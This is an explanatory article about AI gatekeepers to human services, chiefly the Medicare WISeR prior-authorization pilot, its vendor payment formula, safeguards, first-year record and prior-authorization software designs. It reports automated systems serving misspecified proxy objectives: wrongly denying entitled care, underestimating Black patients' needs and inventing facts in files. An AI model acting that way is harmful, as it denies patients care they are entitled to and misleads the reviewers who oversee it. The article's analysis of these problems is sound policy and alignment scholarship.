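# AI systems as mandatory gatekeepers to human services

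## What an AI gatekeeper is and when it is mandatory

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that a person's request must pass before it reaches a human with authority to help. Health insurers use gatekeepers to screen requests for treatment, health services to sort patients at first contact, and public agencies to assess applications for benefits. The claimant is the person who seeks the service, whether a patient, a benefit applicant or a party to a case. The payer is the insurer or public programme that pays for the service, and the vendor is the company that builds or runs the gatekeeper for a payer or institution. Claimants, payers and vendors often want different things from the same software. This makes the gatekeeper an alignment problem, because someone has to work out whose interests it serves, usually without being able to inspect how it works.

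### One request, from the patient to the reviewer

Bill Curry, 65, raises cattle in rural Oklahoma. Every quarter for several years, he has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for an epidural injection to treat back pain. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that on a trip in February 2026 he learned he now needed approval in advance. He got the injection on a second trip about a month later, after driving ten hours in total. The clinic then wanted him to return a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. The new requirement came from WISeR, a pilot in six states in which technology companies review certain procedures for Medicare, the US public insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities.

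Curry had a doctor willing to treat him but no assurance that Medicare would pay. In any doubtful case, that assurance has to come from a clinician working for the technology company. The steps below follow *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Some details come from MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress on the same process in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

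1. The clinic assembles the file: patient and provider details, procedure and diagnosis codes, and visit notes, imaging or treatment history as needed. AI is already at work here, on the clinic's side. In one case study that MACPAC cites, generative AI cut the drafting of a request letter for orthopaedic surgery from one or two hours to ten minutes.
2. The file goes to the vendor's portal, or to the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims, which forwards it. Software can turn a fax into structured data and check for gaps. An incomplete file means **delay**, and sometimes **refusal**: one state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies incomplete requests, gives the reason and directs the provider to resubmit.
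3. Software compares the file with the coverage criteria. If the file meets them, the system can **approve** it with no human involved. CMS wants this to happen wherever possible.
4. Otherwise the system **redirects** the file to a reviewer, such as a pharmacist for a prescription. Under WISeR a clinician must review every "non-affirmation", Medicare's term for a refusal in advance. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if delay could seriously jeopardise the patient's life or health.
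5. After a non-affirmation the clinic can resubmit as often as it likes, and its doctor can ask to discuss the case with a reviewer.

So the software in this chain has no formal power to refuse on medical grounds, but it can still make people wait and shape what the reviewer sees. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, makes the same division of labour a rule. Its system may queue people for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This protects people from automated rejection but does not limit the length of the queue. Curry had to make an extra trip because approval was required, regardless of what the decision would be.

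### What counts as a gatekeeper

Earlier research on call centres and clinics used the word "gatekeeper" for a cheap first stage that people go through before reaching an expensive expert. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a gatekeeper that works through a fixed list of possible solutions. After each failed attempt, it can try the next solution, make a "warm transfer" that passes the customer's details to the expert, or make a "cold transfer" that sends the customer to the next channel without any context. The firm chooses the policy that earns it the most. Chatbots can typically make only cold transfers.

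Dada and colleagues find that adding a chatbot can improve service, partly because it can make it worthwhile for human agents to give better help. But customers in their model see what each channel offers and can decline to use any of them, so a firm with poor service loses business. A patient whose own insurer operates the gatekeeper can't leave as easily, and the result doesn't carry over without that pressure to keep customers.

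Two conditions in the definition determine which systems qualify. First, the request has to go through the system, which rules out an optional adviser. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor can ignore a bad answer and ring the surgery anyway. Second, the claimant has to get past the system to reach the human with authority, which rules out a tool used by an official the claimant has already reached. For example, MACPAC describes a chatbot that caseworkers in one state use to query the manual on long-term care coverage. A wrong answer can badly hurt an applicant, but the applicant can still argue with the caseworker, who can check the manual.

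The gate controls whether a request gets through, so Curry could sit across from his own doctor and still have his request blocked. Not every automated first stage is a gate. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) suggests a service in which clients who are willing to talk to an AI counsellor do so, with human help if needed, and those who prefer a person go straight to one. The AI is not a gate in that service because clients choose whether to use it. It would become one if the wait for a human grew so long that people in distress used the AI because they couldn't wait.

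### Degrees of compulsion

An AI gatekeeper is most clearly mandatory when people have no other way to reach a service. BlackBeltHelp, a company that answers enquiries for colleges, told Dada and colleagues that at least one client offered its users only a chatbot. A Medicaid patient is in much the same position if the plan runs every request through screening software and the patient cannot afford private care.

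More often there is another route, but it is slower or more expensive. The clinic can send its request by post, or the patient can pay the bill.

Some routes around an AI gatekeeper exist on paper, but few people find them. Representatives of patients and providers told MACPAC that they have little visibility into when and how payers use automation. A claimant who doesn't know that software screened a request has no reason to ask for a way around it.

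WISeR is a good test of these distinctions because its official description is "voluntary". According to CGS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, the guidance of Medicare's claims contractor for Ohio, clinics can request approval first or treat the patient and then send the bill. If they send the bill without requesting approval, CGS suspends the claim and forwards it for medical review to the same technology company that would have handled the request. CMS's payment rules for the pilot require a clinician to review each of these claims, so this route does lead to a human. But by then the clinic has done the procedure without knowing whether anyone will pay for it. Ordinarily, only a small percentage of Medicare claims face review before payment, according to Senate record text at congress.wiki (2026).

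The label makes more sense given who is volunteering. McDermott+'s *Three key takeaways from the CMS Innovation Center's new WISeR Model* explains that the "participants" are the technology companies, which applied to take part, while for providers in the six states the scheme is "functionally mandatory". That seems right, since the clinic's way around the gate is costly. Curry has almost no way around it, because his clinic chooses between the two routes. The ordinary route can also be slow. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* cites an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

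A health app is harder to classify when patients can still phone. The UK government wants the NHS App to be the "single digital front door" to the health service in England, with in-person care only "where needed or preferred". *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI triage tool in the app will direct patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and should reach 200,000 people in its first year. If a practice adopts the tool but still answers the phone, the tool's role depends on what happens to callers. It is an adviser if callers reach a person quickly and have access to the same appointments as app users. If app users have taken the appointments by the time someone picks up, the tool is a gatekeeper, and patients who bypass it are worse off. If the receptionist types callers' answers into the same tool, callers go through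 the gatekeeper too, without seeing it. A phone number alone doesn't show which of these applies, so we would need waiting times and appointment data for both routes.

### The three settings and their terms

Payers use gatekeepers mainly for prior authorization, the approval a provider must get from the payer before treatment to be assured of payment. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the official notice of WISeR, calls this approval a "provisional affirmation" of coverage. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) distinguishes prior authorization from claims review, which usually happens after the care. The difference is large for patients, because a refused authorization may well mean no treatment, while a refused claim leaves them with a bill.

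At first contact with a health service, the task is triage, which means sorting requests by urgency and sending each to a service. In benefits offices and tribunals, software may assess eligibility or put the files in order before a caseworker or adjudicator opens them. *AllotNet* notes that the EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them.

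A wrongful denial is the refusal of something the claimant was entitled to under the rules in force. A harsh rule correctly applied therefore produces no wrongful denials, however much harm it does. Cases of missing paperwork are harder to classify, because a refusal can be correct given the file even though the patient was entitled to care. Anyone who counts wrongful denials has to decide whether to include these cases.

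A principal is a party whose interests an agent, human or machine, ought to serve. A gatekeeper may have several principals. Because none of them can specify their interests directly, they give it a proxy objective, a measurable target such as cost or calls closed that stands in for what they want. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used spending on patients' care to measure how much care they needed. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care often costs less because they have less access to it.

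### How common they are

Most accounts cite the figure that 84% of US health insurers use AI. It comes from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Sixteen states sent the survey to large insurers in October 2024 and asked for answers by January 2025. Of the 93 companies that answered, 78 used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance business. These uses include marketing and fraud detection, so the figure is weak evidence of how common AI gatekeepers are.

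Humphreys (2025) points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the regulators' definition deliberately includes generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique that many people would not call AI. But the definition excludes fixed if-then rules, the kind of automation that states and plans most often described to MACPAC, even though these rules can hold up a claimant just as AI can.

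The answers on prior authorization are more useful, though not quite consistent. Of the 76 insurers that sell individual policies, 29 had AI in production to review requests for approval and 4 to review them for denial. In response to separate questions about each area of the business, only 18 insurers reported prior-authorization systems in production, the lowest count of ten areas. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) puts the share at 37%. These figures suggest that between a fifth and two fifths of large insurers had such systems running at the start of 2025. The share has probably grown since, but at least in Medicaid, no federal rule requires states to ask their plans whether they use such systems.

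The low count for denial may understate AI gatekeeping because it excludes systems that only approve requests or refer them to a reviewer. These systems still decide who gets an answer immediately and who has to wait.

### The case for having a gate

Clinicians' time is scarce, and *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats allocating it as a queueing problem in which software takes the requests it can resolve and the limited human capacity goes to the rest. In fraud detection, for instance, automated screening can clear routine transactions and leave the uncertain ones to analysts. States and plans told MACPAC that reviewers have more time for complex requests when software approves the simple ones. Claimants with simple requests also get faster decisions. Vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds in some cases.

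The financial argument is at least as strong. Insurance pools many people's payments, and neither an insured patient nor a doctor who earns a fee for a procedure has much reason to ask whether it is worth the price. MACPAC reports that estimates of wasteful spending in US health care range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year. Some of that waste is fraud, and some injures people. CMS defends its pilot partly by arguing that needless procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection.

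There is now some evidence that a gate of this kind reduces use of the care it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett of WISeR's first six months. Relative to other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states and the other targeted services fell by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the scheme. Researchers regard the targeted services as low-value on average, so much of the drop may be beneficial. But some patients do benefit from these services, and we can't tell from the fall in volume which injections were needless and which ones patients gave up on after a second long drive.

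The study also does not isolate the contribution of AI, because the pilot states got the software and the approval requirement at the same time. MACPAC reported in June 2026 that no study had yet compared rates of denial or wrongful denial with and without automation. The arguments from waste and pooled money support having some approval process, but they would support one staffed entirely by nurses equally well.

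Software most clearly changes the cost of running a gatekeeper. Manual review is expensive, which gives payers a reason to be selective about what they require it for. A chatbot costs a fixed sum to develop and can then handle a virtually unlimited number of enquiries, as Dada and colleagues observe. Stanford HAI reports a resulting fear that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process".

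## Whose objective the gatekeeper serves

Cheaper review can improve a flawed process or make it worse, depending largely on what the payer rewards the reviewer for. At least five parties have a stake in a request for treatment. The claimant wants to get better without a bill they can't afford. The clinician usually wants that too, along with a fee and less paperwork. The payer wants to cover what its rules promise and no more. The vendor wants revenue from its contract with the payer, and a regulator is supposed to hold both to the law. In the WISeR pilot, CMS is both payer and regulator, so it saves money when a vendor refuses a request but also has to catch vendors that refuse too much.

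### From the statute to the software

The claimant has signed none of the documents that determine what the software looks for. In the Medicare statute, Congress allows payment only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". CMS and its regional contractors turn that phrase into coverage criteria for each procedure, and then into a list of records that a clinic must send to show that the patient meets them. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the manual for vendors, instructs them to base their decisions on that list and apply it uniformly. The vendor then builds software that can find the records. In *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a presentation to doctors in Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer describes tuning its AI to find specific information in patients' charts.

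Each of these steps has a good reason. Nobody can program "reasonable and necessary" directly, and a fixed list of records treats clinics alike. But together the steps change the question from whether Bill Curry needs an injection to whether his file contains the right evidence. Patients can then pass or fail because of how well their clinic keeps notes, regardless of how much they need treatment. Now that generative AI can draft a request letter in ten minutes, a good file takes less work to produce, whatever the patient's condition.

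The vendor's contract adds a different aim, because CMS pays the company for refusals that stand. This could influence how sure the vendor requires its system to be before it approves a request unaided, and whether the vendor responds to a missing page with a phone call or a refusal. EFF, a digital-rights group that is suing CMS for records of the pilot, says little is known about the vendors' AI systems. It reports no evidence that any vendor has tuned one to raise its income.

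### Why a written reward is incomplete

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield connect this problem to an old one in economics. A contract can't cover everything the parties care about, because they can't foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Someone who writes a reward function for an AI system faces the same limits, so the reward captures only the part of the aim that the designer could anticipate and measure.

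Contracts between people have the same gaps, yet they often work. Suppose an employer pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because law, custom and common sense supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could use the same sources to fill gaps in their instructions.

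CMS wants WISeR vendors to refuse care that falls outside Medicare's criteria and approve the rest. It can count refusals easily, but someone competent has to reopen the file to check whether a refusal was right. So CMS pays for refusals that nobody has overturned, as a proxy for correct refusals. The payment for an individual refusal doesn't depend on how much pain the patient is in afterwards or what other care they need instead. If a patient who is refused an injection later has surgery because of it, Medicare pays for the surgery and the vendor's payment stays the same.

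We can read the requirement that a clinician confirm every refusal as an attempt to restore the implied terms. Doctors and nurses have professional duties that no payment clause spells out, though how much their sign-off adds in practice is an empirical question. The comparison with the robot that breaks the vase is limited because a vendor's managers, unlike the robot, understand what Medicare is for and have a reputation to protect. An incomplete contract gives them room to profit from wrongful denials, but it doesn't show that they do.

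### How WISeR works

The pilot covers traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one vendor per state. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the vendors as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. The pilot began in January 2026 with 13 services, including epidural steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. The pilot excludes emergency services.

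When a clinic requests approval in advance, the approval is valid for 120 days. Vendors may refuse a request on medical grounds, or because it contains technical errors or lacks required documents. If basic details such as the patient's Medicare number are missing, the vendor should dismiss the request without judging it. Clinics can resubmit a request any number of times, and can use a resubmission to discuss the case with a reviewer. That reviewer must have expertise in the relevant specialty, and the vendor must normally give a decision during the conversation or within 24 hours of it.

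If the clinic instead treats first and bills later, the vendor asks for the medical records once it receives the suspended claim. The clinic has 45 days to send them, and the vendor then has three days to decide. If no records arrive, Medicare's regional contractor denies the claim.

A clinic can't try the first route and then fall back on the second. If it asks in advance, is refused and treats the patient anyway, the contractor denies the claim without further medical review. The clinic or the patient can appeal the denied claim but not the earlier refusal. So to get a decision from anyone other than the vendor, a patient like Curry would need a clinic willing to give the injection after a refusal, submit a claim that is certain to be denied, and then appeal. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that patients can face significant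 out-of-pocket costs when an insurer declines to cover care they have already received. If the clinic or the patient won't take that risk, there is no denied claim to appeal.

A clinic can leave the process altogether if it submits at least ten requests during an assessment period of up to a year and at least 90% of them are approved. A vendor may set a lower threshold but not a higher one. This exemption should spare careful clinics a lot of work, but the vendor has a conflict of interest. It earns nothing from exempt clinics' requests, and its own decisions determine which clinics reach 90%. CMS planned the first exemptions for July 2026. In August, Innovaccer was still preparing for a start in Ohio in early 2027.

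### What CMS pays for

For each refusal in advance that qualifies, CMS calculates the vendor's payment as follows:

**payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The regional benchmark is the average amount that Medicare recently paid for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. CMS uses an average because nobody knows what a clinic would have billed for treatment it never gave. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare was already making those savings. The quality multiplier is 1.00 for vendors that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for those that earn 60 to 84%, and 0.90 for those that earn less.

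Courthouse News gives a lower rate, "as much as 20%" of the savings. CMS amended the payment terms in December 2025, which may explain the difference. The rate in the guide in force since May 2026 is 25%.

For a service with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, the discounted figure is $3,600, and a quarter of that is $900. By this accounting, Medicare avoids spending $4,000, pays the vendor $900 and keeps $3,100. A vendor with the worst quality score gets $810 instead.

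| What happens to the request | Payment at the best quality score | Payment at the worst |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor approves it | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor correctly refuses it and nobody contests the refusal | $900 | $810 |
| The vendor wrongly refuses it and nobody contests the refusal | $900 | $810 |
| The vendor refuses it, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | $0 | $0 |
| The clinic treats anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and an appeal succeeds | $0, after repayment if CMS has already paid | $0, after repayment if CMS has already paid |

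So the gatekeeper earns the same amount from a wrongful denial that nobody challenges as from a correct one. If a patient gives up after the first letter, there is no resubmission and no claim, and without a claim no appeal can take the money back. The gatekeeper can also earn this payment by refusing a request over a missing document, as long as the request contains the basic data CMS needs to calculate the payment.

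CMS treats a request sent after the 120-day limit as a new one. As the guide is worded, the vendor can approve the new request and still keep the payment for its earlier refusal, so Medicare could pay for both the refusal and the treatment. This is probably rare, but it affects clinics that take months to gather records or work out what was missing.

When a clinic treats a patient first and bills later, CMS uses the actual value of the denied claim instead of a regional average, then applies the same discount, rate and multiplier. Vendors therefore earn money only from refusals, whichever route the clinic takes.

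### How far the safeguards reach

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this design discourages improper refusals, partly because a vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the request is resubmitted. A vendor that refuses carelessly therefore has to do the work again for no extra money.

How well this deterrent works depends on how often clinics resubmit. If a vendor wrongly refuses the $4,000 service, its expected gain, leaving penalties aside, is (1 − *p*) × $900 − *p* × *c*, where *p* is the chance that the clinic resubmits in time and wins, and *c* is the vendor's cost of handling that resubmission. If half of the wrongly refused requests are resubmitted and succeed, the refusal is profitable unless each resubmission costs the vendor more than $900. If nine in ten succeed, the break-even cost falls to $100, and an hour or so of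 a specialist's time could make the refusal unprofitable. CMS gives neither *p* nor *c* in its account of the safeguards. The deterrent is strongest for patients whose clinics have the staff to pursue every refusal.

Recoupment, in which CMS takes back a payment after a successful appeal, is limited in the same way. It removes the profit from a refusal only when someone has gone through the treatment, the bill and the appeal, so it has no effect on refusals that nobody contests.

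The quality score covers accuracy and timeliness across a vendor's decisions, so it could in principle capture errors that no patient challenges. But as EFF points out, a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10%. A vendor with 1,000 payable refusals at $900 each earns $900,000. In the worst quality band, it would earn $810 for each and need about 111 more refusals to make up the difference. If this cut were the only penalty, a vendor that raised its refusals by more than a ninth through sloppy work would earn more.

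The stronger threats are audits and what CMS can do after them. The agency says it will regularly check whether decisions match Medicare's criteria, and it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. Auditors can review cases that no clinic has resubmitted, so they can find errors that recoupment misses. A vendor's contract could run to 2031, and the risk of losing it could easily outweigh some extra $900 payments.

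That depends on how many uncontested denials the auditors sample and how CMS responds to what they find. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, a Becker's report, describes a letter in which lawmakers asked when CMS would share its first audit findings and which benchmarks it uses to judge vendors. Without those answers, outsiders have little basis for assessing the one safeguard that could catch a wrongful denial nobody contests.

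### The first-year record

Much of the public evidence comes from the lawsuit EFF filed in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented about 1,000 pages of records in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 pages in October. The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March, and Hanson describes their contents.

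On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the vendor for New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Later that month CMS wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to clinics or patients. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others. It said that the problems were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews, and that by February 28 it was meeting its deadlines.

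In February, CMS complained to Innovaccer that the company's portal for Ohio clinics still wasn't working after a month's extension. The agency demanded a corrective action plan and warned that it would withhold payment if the company missed the new deadlines. In March, it wrote to Virtix, in Washington State, because some of the company's decision letters were blank or had parts missing. In the same letter, CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about Virtix's compliance with the pilot's rules. The released records include no written reply from either company.

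These letters show that CMS was willing to confront its vendors within weeks of the launch. Most of its complaints were about failures that clinics could see, such as missing letters and a broken portal. Only the letter to Virtix raised a concern about the refusals themselves.

EFF found widespread failures to answer within three days, and one status report listed a request unanswered for 83 days. The rushed start explains these delays better than the payment formula does, because a vendor earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Since CMS wouldn't postpone, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the system was ready, which meant giving up any payment on those requests.

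Some of the trouble arose between computer systems. To bill for an approved service, clinics need a tracking number from Medicare's claims system, which CMS estimates takes 24 to 36 hours to create. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that doctors in Arizona were denied payment for services Zyter had approved because the number often arrived days later. If a clinic postpones a procedure until it has the number, the patient still has to wait, even when the AI has worked properly.

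The denial counts are more relevant to the incentive. According to EFF, two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, by contrast, reported an approval rate of about 80% in August. It had logged 45,000 cases since May, dismissed about 22% of them, and was waiting for records on about 15%. The approval rate must refer only to the cases it had decided, since the percentages would otherwise add up to more than 100. On that reading, it had refused between 5,000 and 6,000 requests.

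All six vendors work under the same payment formula, so the formula alone can't explain why one refused most requests and another approved four in five. The figures cover different periods, and the mix of services and the quality of the files may also differ. CMS would need independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals from each state to distinguish strict but correct decisions from wrongful ones. A high refusal rate justifies such a review but doesn't show that the refusals were wrong.

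In March, doctors answering a feedback form about Innovaccer described patients crying in pain while they waited, and operations that clinics had to cancel. The Washington hospitals that reported waits of four to eight weeks also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. These accounts are detailed and consistent with the vendors' own backlog figures, so I see no good reason to doubt that many people waited in pain.

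But they come from people who chose to respond, and they can't show how many patients the pilot harmed or whether any lost care for good. Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that patients lost necessary treatment either. The House Democrats complained in their letter to CMS that the agency had released no comprehensive data on the pilot, and asked for denial rates, appeals and overturned decisions.

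### The pilot in Congress

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* that the notice launching WISeR "substantially affects the rights and obligations" of providers and patients. That makes the notice a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO also found that the notice effectively transfers authority over certain Medicare claims to the vendors, which is hard to reconcile with CMS's description of the pilot as a test of better technology for applying existing criteria.

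The ruling allowed a vote under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a fast procedure for striking down agency rules. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the attempt failed 46 to 50 along party lines in July. Some Republicans have also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to block it through a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). That bill stalled, and the stopgap funding law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running.

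The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would move the deadline to March 19, 2027. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers*, describe the health measures that negotiators want to attach and warn that the package could still fall apart. They list neither the WISeR vendors nor their critics among the winners or losers. Democrats, whose senators voted to end the pilot, take control of both chambers on January 3, so an extension to March would put the next funding deadline before a Congress they lead.

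The outcome matters beyond the 13 services because CMS staff have considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans in later years, according to a June 2025 planning document found by EFF. Waiting several weeks for an injection is bad, but the same wait for treatment of some cancers could reduce the patient's chance of survival.

### Other ways to pay a reviewer

By contrast, Medicare pays its usual regional claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson points out, so they earn the same whether they approve or refuse a claim. This removes the direct reward for a wrongful denial, but it also gives them little reason to work quickly or look hard for waste, since any savings go to Medicare.

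In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government usually pays an insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health, and the insurer pays for the care. If the insurer refuses the $4,000 service, it initially saves the whole $4,000, compared with the $900 that a WISeR vendor would earn. But the insurer may have to pay for the consequences if the patient gets worse, and it can lose dissatisfied members. A WISeR vendor's payment doesn't fall if the patient later needs more expensive care, and patients can't switch to another vendor.

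An insurer can also pay a vendor a fixed fee per member. The vendor then earns nothing extra from a refusal and can most easily raise profits by spending less on each review. If every refusal needs a clinician's time, this may even favour approval. But the insurer still wants savings and decides whether to renew the contract, so the vendor can face pressure to refuse that doesn't appear in the contract's payment terms.

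Economic theory gives a reason to prefer weaker incentives here. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so the principal may do better with a flat payment. In WISeR, avoiding expenditure is measurable, but letting through everyone who qualifies is hard to measure. Flat or cost-based pay would reduce the incentive to refuse, but also the incentive to search for waste.

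Defenders of the pilot can reply that traditional Medicare already distorts incentives in the opposite direction, because it pays doctors a fee for each service and so rewards them for doing more. Yaver (2026) sets out this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, although she is a critic of WISeR. On this view, a reviewer's incentive to refuse treatment offsets the doctor's incentive to provide it.

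The premise is sound, and the fall in targeted services during the first six months is at least consistent with it. But a contest between two interested parties works best when someone neutral decides. In WISeR, the vendor both argues against payment and makes the decision. A neutral decision-maker gets involved only after the clinic has given the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. Overuse is a reason to review requests, but a reviewer on flat pay could do that too.

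Paying the vendor out of savings benefits CMS because it doesn't have to fund the reviews in advance, and the vendor bears the loss if there is little waste to find. CMS could keep part of that advantage by paying for correct decisions, including approvals, and having independent clinicians check a random sample. That would cost more, because CMS would pay for the checks and for approvals that save nothing. But a vendor would no longer earn $900 for turning away someone who was entitled to treatment and never came back.

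## How prior-authorization systems reach a decision

An insurer builds its aims into its software through design choices that patients rarely see, such as which questions to include on the request form. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides some of the best public evidence on these choices. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They focused on post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay, often in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital.

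### From the request form to the reviewer

Intake already affects the outcome. In 2022, a hospital that wanted UnitedHealthcare to approve a nursing-home stay could enter the patient's details online or give them by phone. The calls went to naviHealth, a sister company that manages post-acute care. It gave its staff a list of questions and warned them not to guide callers or suggest answers. This rule makes it harder for hospitals to manipulate the form, but a nurse who misunderstands a question may get no help, and the reviewer then works from a bad answer.

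About 15% of naviHealth's requests still arrived through UnitedHealthcare's main portal, which had a different structure. A naviHealth employee told colleagues that requests entered through naviHealth's own checklist were much less likely to need follow-up. Two patients with the same condition could therefore wait different lengths of time because their hospitals used different forms.

Software or staff then extract facts from the form and the attached medical record, such as the diagnosis, earlier treatments and whether the patient can walk unaided. Checking these facts against the coverage criteria may produce a yes or no for each criterion, a score such as the probability that a reviewer would approve the request, or a draft decision with reasons.

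For the final step, UnitedHealthcare in 2021 considered an "auto authorization model" that sorted requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", with the second group going to a review team. The model factored in how often the company denied the service, the service's potential for fraud and waste, and the money saved by not using a human reviewer. None of these describes the patient, so someone who asked for a service that UnitedHealthcare often denied could have to wait for a reviewer however strong their case was.

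### Three designs and how they fail

The oldest design uses coded rules, with the coverage criteria written as if-then conditions. For example, the software might approve a spinal injection if the file contains a matching diagnosis code, a scan and a record of six weeks of physiotherapy. CVS used a "rules engine" of this kind to approve some requests. Rules are easy to check because the system can show which condition failed, but they work badly when a document is missing. If another clinic never sent a patient's physiotherapy notes, that patient gets the same result as one who never tried physiotherapy.

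A second design predicts an outcome from the records of past patients. CVS had a model that estimated how likely a request was to be approved, and other models estimate how many days of care a patient will need. These predictions can be accurate on average but badly wrong for an unusual patient, especially if the data omit what makes the patient unusual. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that tools for deciding when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on support at home. Without that data, a tool would give the same answer for a man whose daughter can look after him and an otherwise similar man who lives alone up three flights of stairs.

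The developer also has to choose what to predict. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The stated goal was to make the correct decision early and avoid later reversals. But a model that predicts appeals directs attention to the patients most likely to appeal, and many people who are wrongly refused never do. The Senate staff reported discussions of this idea but no working system.

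Language models, the newest of the three, can compare a doctor's notes with the text of a policy. A model can recognise that "PT x 6 wks, no relief" meets a requirement for failed physiotherapy, even if nobody entered the right code. It can also misread a plan for six weeks of physiotherapy as a record of completed treatment, or invent a treatment that isn't in the file. A reviewer can catch many invented facts by making the software quote the passage it relied on. If the model overlooks something, there is no quotation to check, so the reviewer has to read the whole file to find the omission.

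A vendor can combine all three designs. For example, a language model can extract facts, rules can match them with the policy, and a statistical model can decide which requests need a reviewer. This makes mistakes in the early steps harder to spot. If the language model records "no physiotherapy" from an ambiguous note, the rules are applied to that entry as they would be to any other fact.

### What we know about accuracy

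Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and three colleagues reviewed AI tools for coverage decisions in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They drew on surveys, vendors' online offerings and their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals. Their summary for Stanford HAI lists three likely benefits: AI can approve clearly allowable requests, help clinics submit complete files, and help write appeals. Approving clearly allowable requests could help many people, since Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023.

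Mello and her colleagues also found reasons to doubt that insurers would notice when the tools make mistakes. Many insurers don't document the accuracy of their models or test them for bias, and one large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, far too many to oversee properly. Staff who handle claims often lack clinical expertise and work under extreme time pressure, so they may miss a fact the AI made up. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. The researchers write that there is little concrete evidence of how well the tools work in insurance, and Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers hadn't shared the information that would support their claims that the tools are beneficial.

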